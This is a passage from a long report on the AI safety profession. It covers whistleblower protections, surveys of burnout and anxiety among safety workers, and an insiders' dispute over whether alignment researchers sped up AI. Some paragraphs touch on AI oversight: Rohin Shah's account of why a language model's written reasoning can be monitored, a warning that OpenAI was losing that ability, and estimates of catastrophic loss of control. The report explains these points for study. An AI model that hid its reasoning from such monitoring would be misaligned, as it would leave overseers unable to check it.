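A listing also changes what a company can safely say, because investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic's lawyers therefore have a new reason to check both employees' public remarks about its models and the company's own reassurances. A gap like the one METR found between the public and private risk reports would be riskier for Anthropic now that shareholders might rely on the public one.

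### What whistleblower law covers

The listing gave Anthropic's staff one more legal protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies to punish employees who report fraud against shareholders. OpenAI had not listed its shares, so its staff did not gain this protection.

California's SB 53, which deals with AI directly, has protected employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents since January 2026. They can report violations of the law itself or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which former OpenAI employees had requested in their 2024 letter. In Europe, a 2019 whistleblower directive has covered violations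 of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, though it does little for employees in San Francisco.

| Law | What an employee can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Fraud against shareholders and violations of securities rules | A superior, a federal agency or Congress |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | A superior, a colleague with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority |
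| EU directive | Violations of EU law, including the AI Act | An internal channel, a public authority or, in some emergencies, the public |

Neither American law lists private evaluators such as METR among those who can receive a protected report. An employee who thinks an evaluator has missed something important is safer telling the attorney general than the evaluator, even if the company invited the evaluator in to find such things. In a statement for a Senate hearing on rogue AI that autumn, the researcher Alex Turner called for stronger whistleblower protections.

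SB 53 might still help someone in Korbak's position, because he had also raised his concerns inside the company. He would have to show that a protected warning contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. A court could see the messages and rules that were not public.

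## What the work does to the people who do it

Few people in AI safety will ever need a whistleblower law. They mostly describe more ordinary strain. They find it hard to stop working and feel guilty when they do. The surveys that measure this are small, and the most quoted one also covered people outside AI safety.

### About eighty respondents

Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, discussed that survey with Luisa Rodriguez in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in June 2026. His team had asked people who work on large, neglected problems about their psychological difficulties. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people quit partway through. Rodriguez puts the overall number at about 80. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

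Respondents chose a median of six difficulties from a list. The most common was trouble switching off after work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety (54%). About half (52%) said such problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

Very few had what Greenberg would call a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Rodriguez was surprised and wondered whether the questionnaires had missed something. Greenberg answered that those diagnoses describe particular patterns, and that people can struggle a good deal without fitting them.

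A post on the Effective Altruism Forum used the figures to describe AI safety, though the respondents also included people who work on animal welfare and people who build the effective altruism community. Its writer conceded in a footnote that he had not checked whether those in AI safety answered differently. People who are struggling may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, which would raise the percentages, but anyone who had already quit because of the strain was unlikely to be among the respondents, which would lower them. The question about how hard the work had been on people's mental health had no option for people whose mental health had improved, and a couple of respondents complained about that.

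The forum poster also asked Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, how much work AI safety loses to these problems. It estimated 6 to 7% of the field's output, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3 and 13%. For a field of 1,100 full-time equivalents, that is the work of about 70 people. He had only skimmed the model's reasoning. A commenter pointed out that the belief that makes people anxious is also why they changed careers and work so hard, so the field could not simply remove the anxiety and keep everything else.

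### Sick leave at the testing institute

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several people at Britain's AI Security Institute had gone on sick leave because of stress. Babel's Ukrainian summary of the article adds that they were receiving psychological help and that four other sources said tight testing deadlines were affecting staff. A former employee told the newspaper that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially worried by the latest jump in AI's abilities, which now included creating viruses that don't exist in nature.

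Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* gives a similar account of the causes. The institute's staff were testing unreleased models on a demanding schedule while worrying about how quickly those models were improving and spreading. A former employee thought that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can make the culture and management style very stressful and occasionally toxic.

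Any employer with enough staff will have people off sick with stress, and without a rate or figures from earlier years, nobody outside the institute can tell whether "several" was unusual. The complaint about deadlines is better supported, because several people made it and it follows from how the institute works. Outside testers can't start until a company hands over a model, their results are most useful before the model launches, and the company controls both dates. Experienced testers are also hard to replace, so each absence reduces the amount of independent testing Britain can do.

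Some testers also find the testing itself distressing. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, by Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, discusses the mental health of red teams, people who look for a model's faults by pretending to be malicious users. Someone who spends the day asking a chatbot for help with an atrocity may go home upset, whatever they think about superintelligence. The summaries of the Financial Times article do not list this kind of distress among the institute's problems.

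The newspaper also described burnout at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reported that some researchers had resigned because of the psychological burden. The best-known people to leave mostly cited their employers' conduct, so it is hard to say how common such resignations were. Fear seems to have been widespread. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon told the BBC people still at the companies were frightened. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes months of conversations with dozens of insiders who sounded "increasingly spooked".

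They were not all afraid of the same thing. In February 2026, the OpenAI engineer Hieu Pham wrote that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing". In the post, which The New Indian Express' *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost* quotes, he asked what would be left for people to do once AI became too good at everything, but did not mention anyone dying.

### Constant alarm

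Before the podcast, Rodriguez interviewed therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. Many of their patients had started out excited. Rodriguez had been excited too. She felt she had learned something important that most people were ignoring, and she found it as interesting as a good science-fiction novel. For some patients, the excitement gave way to a low-grade state of emergency. They checked the news and X compulsively and felt they could not slow down because there was so little time.

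People often don't get used to bad news, even after a lot of it. Greenberg explains why with the story of a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. The friend studies the weather reports before each trip and cancels if they look doubtful. This teaches him that flying is safe for people who watch the weather constantly, rather than safe in general, so he stays anxious. A researcher who reads every story about a new model is in much the same position. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, the story only reminds them of a danger they already knew about.

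Rodriguez raised the objection that flying is fairly safe, whereas these people have concluded that advanced AI is not. But reading another post about AI does not make AI any safer, and the reader loses just as much sleep to the habit even if the fear is justified.

### Guilt and devotion

Someone trying to prevent extinction can always do a little more, unlike a paramedic, whose shift ends. One survey respondent wrote that "'I did enough today' almost never arrives". Another described swinging between frantic work and burnt-out procrastination.

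Greenberg usually answers that overwork makes people less productive. An athlete who wanted only to win at the Olympics would still take days off, because training at full intensity every day leads to injury. This argument is persuasive to people who feel entitled to rest only if it makes them more productive, but he thinks it is incomplete. People who must justify everything by its good effects end up claiming they see their friends in order to work better, when they really just like them.

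Social life adds to the pressure. In a community that admires people for doing good, Greenberg says, members can end up competing over who can "grind themselves the hardest", well beyond what anyone else admires. Rodriguez had told herself that she wanted to work longer hours purely for the results, but when she thought about it, she also wanted her manager to think well of her. And she suspected that she was special, one of the few people who might make a difference, so every evening off seemed like a serious loss. This belief naturally comes with imposter feelings, since anyone who thinks the work needs exceptional people will wonder whether they are one.

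Living among colleagues makes it harder to get away from work. One organiser spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a shared workplace in the San Francisco Bay Area for people from many AI safety groups, and wrote about it on the Effective Altruism Forum. He describes someone who already did some AI safety work and arrived fairly sure of making a major life change for the field, but burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional path. The workload alone did not seem to explain the burnout. People talked about AI safety over lunch, lived with others who worked on AI, and went to evening events on the same subject. A colleague of the organiser was bothered to find that he had picked up so much of other people's gestures and way of speaking that someone could tell whom he had been imitating.

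People elsewhere have the opposite problem. A forum commenter who had gone home to Philadelphia found it "a bit crazymaking" to think about AI safety at all when hardly anyone nearby understood or supported it.

### Families, friends and children

In Greenberg's survey, 32% reported loneliness and 28% reported difficulties in relationships. The therapists told Rodriguez about patients whose friends and relatives thought they were alarmist or had joined a cult. Some patients had also lost close friendships over disagreements within the field. One person might take a job at OpenAI, for example, while a friend thinks the company is bringing extinction closer and sees the job as contributing to it.

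Greenberg advises people to talk about how the work makes them feel and to stop arguing about the facts. A mother who thinks AI is harmless can still sympathise with a son who finds his job upsetting. Rodriguez doubted that this would work with everyone she knew, and expected some of them to decide she was slightly insane.

Decisions about children are especially hard for people who think the next few years may be the most important of their careers. They can postpone having a child or give up the idea, but they do not know whether they have two years or twenty. Rodriguez chose to have a child, and describes having to grieve for the part of herself that wanted to work 80 hours a week and thought anything less was immoral. The same uncertainty affects smaller choices, such as whether to save for retirement.

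Relatives may see things that colleagues miss, because they knew the person before. The organiser who wrote about Constellation planned to interview people in AI safety in autumn 2026 and, where possible, their parents, partners and old friends. He distinguished between opinions that are easy to confuse. For example, a father might accept that AI is dangerous and still think his daughter was wrong to leave university over it, or he might consider the problem serious but the organisations amateurish.

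### Extinction or the job market

Some people who treat or write about this distress think it comes from the subject itself. In *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to ai safety*, the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov reports patterns that he considers highly specific to his clients, and he attributes them to AI safety being "not an ordinary field". He is well placed to notice such patterns, but he sees only people who have sought help. *knowing too much alone* suggests a parallel with climate scientists, who grow more distressed about the future as evidence accumulates and know few people who can discuss that distress without dismissing it or making it worse. Its author admitted to reasoning by analogy and knew of no study that had looked for this in AI safety.

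Another explanation blames effective altruism. *ea is bad for mental health* argues that some of the movement's principles are incompatible with good mental health, so counselling can't fix the problem unless the philosophy changes. Greenberg, more mildly, thinks people are more likely to burn out if they fully accept utilitarianism, the view that one should always do whatever produces the most wellbeing. This would explain the guilt about resting, and it would apply equally to someone working on the problem of factory farming.

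The least flattering explanation is that AI safety is a competitive profession full of young people with insecure jobs. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum supported this by comparing Greenberg's figures with studies of early academic careers. The commenter had used a chatbot to find those studies.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Academic figure | What the academic study counted |
|---|---|---|---|
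| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% | PhD students who ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter feelings | 60% | 42% | Australian PhD students with frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% or 39% | Symptoms of an anxiety disorder, in two different studies |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% or 26.5% | Symptoms of depression, in two different studies |
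| Loneliness | 32% | 24% | Doctoral researchers in Berlin who were severely or very severely lonely |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% | 51% | Postdocs who had considered leaving over work-related mental health |

The last column shows that the figures are not closely comparable. A student can rank work–life balance among five concerns without having trouble switching off. The Berlin researchers answered during the Covid pandemic, when many people were lonely, but their study counted only severe loneliness. Greenberg's respondents could report loneliness of any degree. The two academic figures for anxiety differ by more than a factor of two, so AI safety looks either slightly worse than academia or much worse, depending on the study. The samples range from thousands of postdocs around the world to 222 researchers in one city.

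The row on leaving is the most useful. Greenberg's figure includes people who had only thought about cutting back, yet it is lower than the figure for postdocs who had considered leaving altogether. Percentages as high as Greenberg's also occur in jobs that have nothing to do with human extinction, so they alone are not evidence that the subject is to blame. The comparison can't establish that the two groups suffer equally.

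One commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that academia is notorious for low pay, too many PhDs and temporary contracts, while AI safety has plenty of money. If people in AI safety are just as unhappy, something else must be the cause, most likely the prospect of catastrophe. Bene replied that much of the field does face those pressures, because so many people live on short fellowships and grants. A fellowship usually lasts months, compared with years for a postdoc's contract. Bene accepted that some fellowships pay well and did not deny that fear of catastrophe contributes to the unhappiness.

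A survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand fits Bene's account. Only 17 of them worked in AI safety, and the other 20 hoped to. An organiser of the local community interviewed 35 people, then used a questionnaire to ask respondents to rate, from 0 to 5, how much various obstacles had held them back. A lack of well-paid local jobs scored highest, at 3.11, followed by a lack of mentors, at 3.03. Of the 36 people who answered a question about loneliness, 26 had felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing an AI safety career. And 83% had felt negative emotions at least sometimes.

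The organiser said he was not a trained social scientist and that there would be errors. The questions were also skewed towards looking for work as the explanation for negative emotions. The examples in them were low confidence, self-doubt and fear of failure, which one would expect in people looking for work, and there was no question about dread of extinction.

Only 22% of Greenberg's respondents chose fear of death, and 29% chose hopelessness or depression. If fear of extinction were directly causing most of the harm, those answers should rank nearer the top. The most common complaints were ones that ambitious people in other professions might make. Belief in the danger could still be the cause if it makes people feel they have no right to stop working. A senior programme manager who knew many people in the field suspected this after seeing heavy burnout among people who did not work especially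 long hours.

Job insecurity is also a poor explanation for sick leave at the British institute, where the government employs the testers. The former employee's complaint about toxic management suggests how the explanations might combine, with managers excusing bad habits because the mission is urgent. Junior people at Constellation similarly told the organiser there that some of their seniors were brilliant in an emergency but much less reliable about ordinary things, such as telling an assistant what they wanted. A newcomer who commented on *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to ai safety* found the community less supportive than other technical fields and had begun to question whether to work in it.

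Some respondents told Greenberg that their anxiety had fallen once they started working on the problem. They had already been frightened, and the job gave them something to do about it. The right comparison for them is with equally worried people who work in an unrelated field, such as insurance.

Greenberg's team could test part of this with answers it already has. Animal welfare workers deal with enormous suffering but do not expect it to kill them. If their answers resemble those of the AI safety workers, the fear of extinction probably adds little. A new survey could compare people on permanent contracts with people on three-month grants, or an AI company's safety staff with colleagues who build its models. If the safety staff and the model builders were equally exhausted, that would count against the fear-of-extinction theory, though Coxon's former colleagues who built models were apparently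 frightened too.

### Late thanks

In September 2026, when politicians and television presenters had suddenly started talking about extinction, someone who had spent years discussing AI risk posted a complaint on LessWrong. He was glad the public was beginning to understand, but he suspected that people who had held unpopular positions for the past five years would get little thanks, and he wished someone would give him a pat on the back. He called the feeling ugly and said he did not endorse it. He also remained less worried about AI than most of his readers.

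Several people thanked him. One had noticed that he never took a job at an AI company. Another, who had been concerned since about 1999, had avoided any work that might make AI more powerful and had encouraged other people over the years. This person could not tell whether all that had done good, had no effect, or even done harm. The reward was an adult life spent among friends who cared about the same things.

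Someone who refused to build large models in the first place had no resignation to announce, so the public couldn't see that decision. Coxon resigned in front of tens of millions of people after spending three years helping to build such models.

A newcomer to the site credited the early worriers with making the concern harder to dismiss as a fashion, because they had held it before ChatGPT existed. Another reader wrote that spreading a message takes skill as well as effort. He thought many public warnings did more harm than good because they sounded angry, and people tend to reject arguments from those who sound like their enemies. Another wrote, almost enviously, that many people have lost their religion and found nothing to replace it, while the man asking for a pat on the back had a purpose.

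### Therapists, peers and deadlines

Volunteers began organising help before the field became famous. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2022) is a list of resources that its compiler expanded in April 2023, after a year of rapid progress in AI. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* proposed several services, including structured therapy offered before people are in trouble, and estimated that they would cost about $300,000 in total.

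By 2026 more help seemed to be available than people used. One directory listed 80 therapists and coaches. In nearly five years of work, one coach had received perhaps a dozen inquiries from effective altruists outside conferences, and had taken on fewer than half of them. Yet the man who wrote the forum post on AI safety's mental health problems had not found the lists very useful when he was looking for a therapist. One reason may be that too few of the people listed understand the work.

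A therapist who doesn't understand a safety researcher's fear may treat it with the usual methods of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT teaches patients to examine the thoughts behind their distress, often by weighing the evidence for and against them. This helps someone who believes a friend hates them because of an unanswered text message, but it is little use to a researcher who has spent years weighing the evidence about AI and concluded that the danger is real. Greenberg prefers an exercise from the psychiatrist David Burns, in which patients imagine a dial that controls their fear and decide where to set it. This lets them reconsider how frightened they need to be without changing their opinion of the risk. Rodriguez had thought her fear was proportionate to the problem, but when offered the dial, she said she would turn it far down, though not to zero.

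Rethink Wellbeing, a charity, runs free, peer-led CBT groups. Its operations lead wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that earlier groups suggested a possible gain of four to eight productive hours a week, and that the charity wanted to make AI safety a priority for its next round in November 2026. A gain of that size, 10 to 20% of a 40-hour week, would justify the cost many times over. But the figure comes from the organisation that runs the groups, and the earlier participants were effective altruists in general rather than AI safety researchers specifically. She also mentioned no comparison group, and because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, many would have improved somewhat anyway.

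Greenberg also asked what had helped. Therapy, medication and talking to friends and family stood out among the things respondents had tried. They advised newcomers to find a pace they could keep up, have friends outside the field, and act on early signs such as bad sleep. These are recollections, so they can't show what would have happened without therapy or medication. Greenberg was also promoting a self-help book released the same day as the podcast.

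Some treatments have better evidence among patients in general. Greenberg describes behavioural activation as one of the most effective for depression. Depressed people write down things they used to enjoy and do them, even though they expect to get nothing out of it. They predict how much they will enjoy each activity, rate it afterwards, and usually find they guessed too low. This may partly explain why some respondents felt better once they started working on AI risk. Nobody appears to have tested whether a version designed for AI safety workers works better than the ordinary one.

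Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, has invited applications that could cover projects of this kind. Therapy may help a tester sleep, but it is up to AI companies to give the British institute another week with a model, and up to employers to make sure managers answer messages.

A forum commenter from another safety-critical industry described regular meetings where people with the same responsibilities at different organisations worked through technical and operational problems, within limits set by commercial secrecy. The meetings were not meant as therapy, but they helped the commenter, who felt less alone with a difficult safety problem after learning that others were struggling with it too. AI companies could allow similar meetings, but their staff would need to know what they may tell each other. In October, the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed were still asking the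 company for clear rules about that.

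## Whether the field's influence made things safer: the insiders' dispute

Some people in AI safety suspect that their field helped start the race it wanted to prevent. Concern about AI was among the motives for founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy and FTX, two of the field's main donors, funded OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. Safety researchers took jobs at all three companies, and a training method they developed helped turn language models into products.

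Daniel Filan, who works in the field, compared this to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. In that case, he said, "you might think that something was going wrong".

### Seventeen interviews

Filan was one of 17 people Euan McLean interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). McLean asked them how human-level AI might arrive, how it could cause a catastrophe, what might prevent one, and what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. He looked for senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds whom he could easily reach, so they are not a representative sample. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many of the interviewees criticised it.

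| Mistake | People who named it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring the three companies into existence | 5 |
| Deferring too much to a few leading thinkers | 4 |
| Being too cosy with the companies | 3 |
| Neglecting policy and public opinion | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause | 3 |

These are minimum counts, because McLean did not raise every topic with everyone. Five people thought the companies' existence was probably bad, but the other twelve did not necessarily disagree. Jamie Bernardi had doubts, but thought OpenAI might have done some good by releasing ChatGPT, which got policymakers interested. Adam Gleave was harsher, saying the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

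Some of these complaints look dated, since few people could now accuse the field of neglecting policy. Three interviewees opposed campaigning for a pause and one supported it, but by 2026 many staff at the leading companies were asking for tools to slow AI development. Nobody has repeated the interviews, so it is unclear how many of the 17 have changed their minds. The complaint about the companies has become much more detailed, largely because of another interviewee, Richard Ngo.

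### Ngo's charge

Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021. His essay *What just happened?* (2026) is subtitled *Pragmatism and Pessimization*, and "pessimization" is his word for producing the opposite of what you set out to achieve. He argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI that the line between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. He doubts that anyone can reliably work out whether speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he is confident that people who tend to defeat their own goals should not have great power.

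Ngo starts by arguing that researchers increasingly chose projects by asking whether the work would advance alignment more than capabilities. To answer, they had to guess what would happen if they did not do the project, and someone who wants a particular job can usually find a guess that justifies taking it. Colleagues could have challenged bad guesses, but the community was reluctant to criticise powerful people or question their motives. Ngo includes himself in this criticism. He recently found that he had once downvoted a post about the lack of criticism of AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI.

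Paul Christiano supplied much of the intellectual case for the new approach. He argued that AI would improve gradually, and that people might build human-level AI with roughly the methods they already had, which he called "prosaic" AI. If he was right, researchers could start work on alignment at once, using ordinary neural networks. Ngo thinks both predictions have proved right. He faults Christiano for joining OpenAI to work on projects that colleagues justified on very different grounds, and for not criticising the company in public while he was there. People then treated his successful predictions as evidence for OpenAI's strategy. Ngo singles out Christiano because he was the most influential, and says that Ngo himself and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better.

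Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike had each proposed a way for people to supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge directly. In practice they took reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which had used people's judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and applied it to language models. They saw this as a first step. Ngo says the next step more or less never came, and that a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same work.

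Dario Amodei pushed OpenAI to train larger language models, arguing partly that safety researchers needed a model they could talk to about human values. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this internally and Irving supported it. By 2021 OpenAI was building WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Some alignment researchers joined the project because they thought a model that could look things up might be more honest. ChatGPT grew out of this project, and one member of the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

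By then Irving had moved to DeepMind, whose senior scientists had paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. Ngo quotes Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, which says Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". Irving helped start DeepMind's first large language model in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Sparrow, which DeepMind presented as alignment research, later contributed to Gemini, Google's main AI model. Anthropic's first paper described a general-purpose assistant as a "laboratory for alignment", which meant building the assistant to have something to align.

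In 2022, alignment researchers at all three companies were working on chatbots. Each group could say that someone else would build one anyway. Ngo's sharpest point is that this "someone else" was most likely another group of alignment researchers, who were saying the same thing.

Ngo relies a good deal on memory and private conversations, and he withdrew one of his accusations after readers disputed it. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, data and computing power. Readers replied that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and one said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it.

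His diagnosis is also disputed. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply to his earlier writing about activist movements, argues that most such failures have ordinary causes. Ngo has moved slightly toward that view. A reader showed him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI, had praised one of its papers on human feedback for measuring the point at which the method broke down. Ngo said this made him a bit more inclined to see the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

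### What the defenders say

Someone could accept most of this history and still think safety researchers were right to join the companies. One reader asked Ngo to imagine that everyone worried about extinction had stayed away for the past 15 years. In that scenario, Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have continued their AI work, though more slowly. When AI became dangerous, the companies' leaders would have had no record of warning about it, and senators would not have known the safety researchers.

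Recent events give this some support. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 extinction statement, OpenAI shelved a model after its own alignment tests, and Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. People who had never worried about losing control of AI would have had less reason to do these things.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced AI, wrote the most careful reply. He told Ngo that he would have made many of Christiano's choices, and that he ought to change course if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had counted the costs and assumed the benefits were close to zero. Today's models could do great damage and mostly don't. People can roughly follow their reasoning, and the models are useful for work that nobody can score automatically, such as investigating an AI system's misbehaviour. Marks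 credited safety research with part of this. He also defended starting with RLHF, arguing that a researcher who tried a more complicated method first could not tell whether the complications had helped.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in December 2025 why people can monitor a language model's thinking. The model passes information through its layers in one direction and can send a result back to the start only through the text it writes. It therefore has to write out at least some of any long piece of reasoning. It also learns most of its skills from human writing, so it reasons best in human language. Shah expected monitoring to remain useful for perhaps four or five years.

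If he is right, the researchers who pushed for language models may have steered companies towards a safer kind of AI than the game-playing agents DeepMind preferred. Ngo doubts this was their real reason. He says people who feared reinforcement learning should have been slower to add it to language models. In 2026, Tomek Korbak warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking, which suggests the advantage may not last as long as Shah expected.

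Shah told 80,000 Hours that outsiders should think of an AI company as apathetic, not as an enemy. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed and fluency in many languages, and a change made for safety can interfere with several of the others. He advised outsiders to propose a specific change, with evidence that it will do no harm elsewhere, though that is much easier for someone who works at the company.

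Rohin Shah considers a catastrophe plausible but unlikely, and thinks a global pause is out of reach mainly because people disagree about the danger. He would therefore rather produce evidence, which both sides can welcome because each expects it to support their view. His team usually plans between three months and five years ahead, according to the interview excerpt in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*. This strategy works only if clear evidence arrives while there is still time to act on it. Shah expects to see many of the problems in advance, but he admits that success with current models is weak evidence about superhuman ones.

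### Would it have happened anyway?

One case of restraint suggests that staying out of the race achieves little. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back for fear of speeding up the race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race sped up anyway. One of Ngo's readers wondered whether the world would have been better off if Anthropic had gone first and gained the influence that came with it.

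The other case concerns the simple trick of asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step. In a reply to Ngo, a researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team recalled urging the open research group EleutherAI not to publicise the trick, which became standard anyway. The researcher doubts that keeping quiet made much difference and might not do it again.

DeepMind's history suggests the opposite. If its scientists were neglecting language models until Irving arrived, the company, though rich and capable, might have gone on neglecting them for some time. One reader guessed that the safety community had sped up AI by two to four years at most, but did not explain the estimate. Even two years would matter a great deal to someone who thinks little time remains to solve alignment.

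Part of the dispute is about what to compare the real world with. A reader called Tom told Ngo that alignment would be further ahead, at today's level of AI, if everyone in the field had refused to work on capabilities and had built more groups like METR. Another reader, Lukas, thought alignment would be worse in a world with no safety community. Both could be right, because the field may have done some good but much less than it could have.

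Not everyone would agree that speeding up AI was harmful. If chips keep improving whether or not anyone trains large models, developers who hold back let unused computing power build up. People in the field call this an "overhang". Whoever finally uses it may leap from a weak system to a dangerous one. If developers start early, they have to wait for new chips, which gives everyone longer to adapt to each generation of models.

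Ngo objects that safety researchers used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public interest, each time assuming that something else would limit progress. The most plausible limit was the supply of chips, but ChatGPT's success brought in the money to make more of them. Ngo had taken Sam Altman's version of the argument seriously until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories. Lukas defends the narrower claim that if AI systems begin to improve their own software, they will do so more slowly with fewer chips to run on. He accepts that this benefit has to be weighed against the process starting earlier.

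Nobody can test how the decade would have gone without the field's influence, but records could narrow the disagreement. DeepMind's and Google's internal plans from 2018 to 2020 would show whether either company was preparing to train a large language model, and how soon.

### Where alignment research ends

There is more evidence about how far alignment research improves products. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to those of a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ngo cites this against Christiano, who thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar impact if OpenAI had just trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo takes the larger model to be one trained by imitation, but if it was the original GPT-3, the result does not test Christiano's claim. Another problem, raised by Beth Barnes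 of METR, is that OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please those same raters. Ngo later accepted that this might considerably shrink RLHF's hundredfold advantage.

*Safetywashing* measured the overlap more broadly. One of its authors told Ngo that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested, including those for following human preferences, were highly correlated with models' general capabilities. A company could therefore improve its safety scores just by building a more capable model. But the correlation does not show that safety research speeds up capabilities. A reader also asked whether anyone had checked it on the models of 2025 and 2026.

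Shah and Ngo draw opposite conclusions from the overlap between alignment and capabilities research. Shah told 80,000 Hours that practical alignment research looks "very, very, very similar" to capabilities research. He finds this reassuring because an AI system that speeds up one should also speed up the other, provided companies are willing to devote computing power to alignment. The experience of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests that this condition is hard to meet. Ngo finds the overlap alarming because Anthropic's attempt to automate alignment research will probably help to automate capabilities research too.

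Marks accepts that progress on alignment will almost inevitably make AI more valuable, because many of the faults customers notice are alignment faults. Some of Ngo's readers conclude that companies will fix those faults without help, and that safety researchers should work on problems no customer is paying to solve. Others answer that it is very hard to make progress on such problems before the relevant systems exist. Neither side estimates how many months a particular piece of alignment research saved developers of more powerful models, which they would need to know to weigh that speedup against the research's benefits.

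### Can insiders stay independent?

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk, and he asked the world to judge the company by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

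Ngo publicly objected and gave up his membership of Constellation, a shared workplace where Christiano's ideas have been especially influential. He thinks companies captured AI safety because people in the field would not speak honestly about them, and he took the appointment as a commitment to keep quiet about OpenAI. Others asked Christiano whether he had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021. He confirmed publicly for the first time that he had, and said that he held no OpenAI shares when he joined the American government's institute and holds none now. One of those who had asked found his explanation reasonable.

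The committee has formal authority. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee is part of the foundation's board, which controls the company. A reader of Christiano's statement quoted an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the committee halt a release. But nine people, including Altman, sat on the boards of both the foundation and the company it is supposed to control. Christiano was only the second member of the foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's.

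He has continued to warn about AI since taking his new post. According to 80,000 Hours, he argued in the 2026 Hinton Lectures that AI's capabilities will probably grow much faster in 2027 and 2028. However, Ngo expected him to avoid criticising OpenAI in particular, and a director can warn about the whole industry more easily than he can criticise OpenAI by name.

Companies can also discourage candour without a contract. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff told Ngo that researchers used to be advised to dismiss existential risk as science-fiction alarmism when asked about it. The pressure came more from middle managers than from the top, and changing the policy took months of internal argument.

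Shah acknowledges that his team can advise against releasing a model, and his manager can take the advice further, but Google's chief executive can overrule them. He told 80,000 Hours that wanting a veto means treating the company as an adversary, which he thinks is unhealthy. Yet he strongly favours outside auditors, partly because they would not share the biases of people who work there. Marks says Anthropic's leaders generally respond well to good arguments, and that if they have fooled him, they would probably fool a newcomer too. Marks thinks gaining influence inside a company is a weak reason to join it.

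All this testimony comes from people who chose to speak. Companies could publish how often safety staff advised against a launch and how often executives agreed, which would show whether the advice changes anything.

### Judging one's own part

Someone with a job offer has to decide before these questions are settled. A single researcher has a tiny effect on the industry, and the company will probably hire somebody else if they decline. If everyone in a small community reasons this way, the company gets all the staff it needs and nobody feels responsible.

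Ngo compares such reasoning to that of an investor who believes the market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. The investor's own money makes the bubble bigger. Ngo suggests that people choose as if they were deciding for many others like them. This rule guards against the excuse that one person doesn't matter, but it doesn't settle the choice, because the reader who imagined every worried person staying away applied much the same rule and concluded that they should join.

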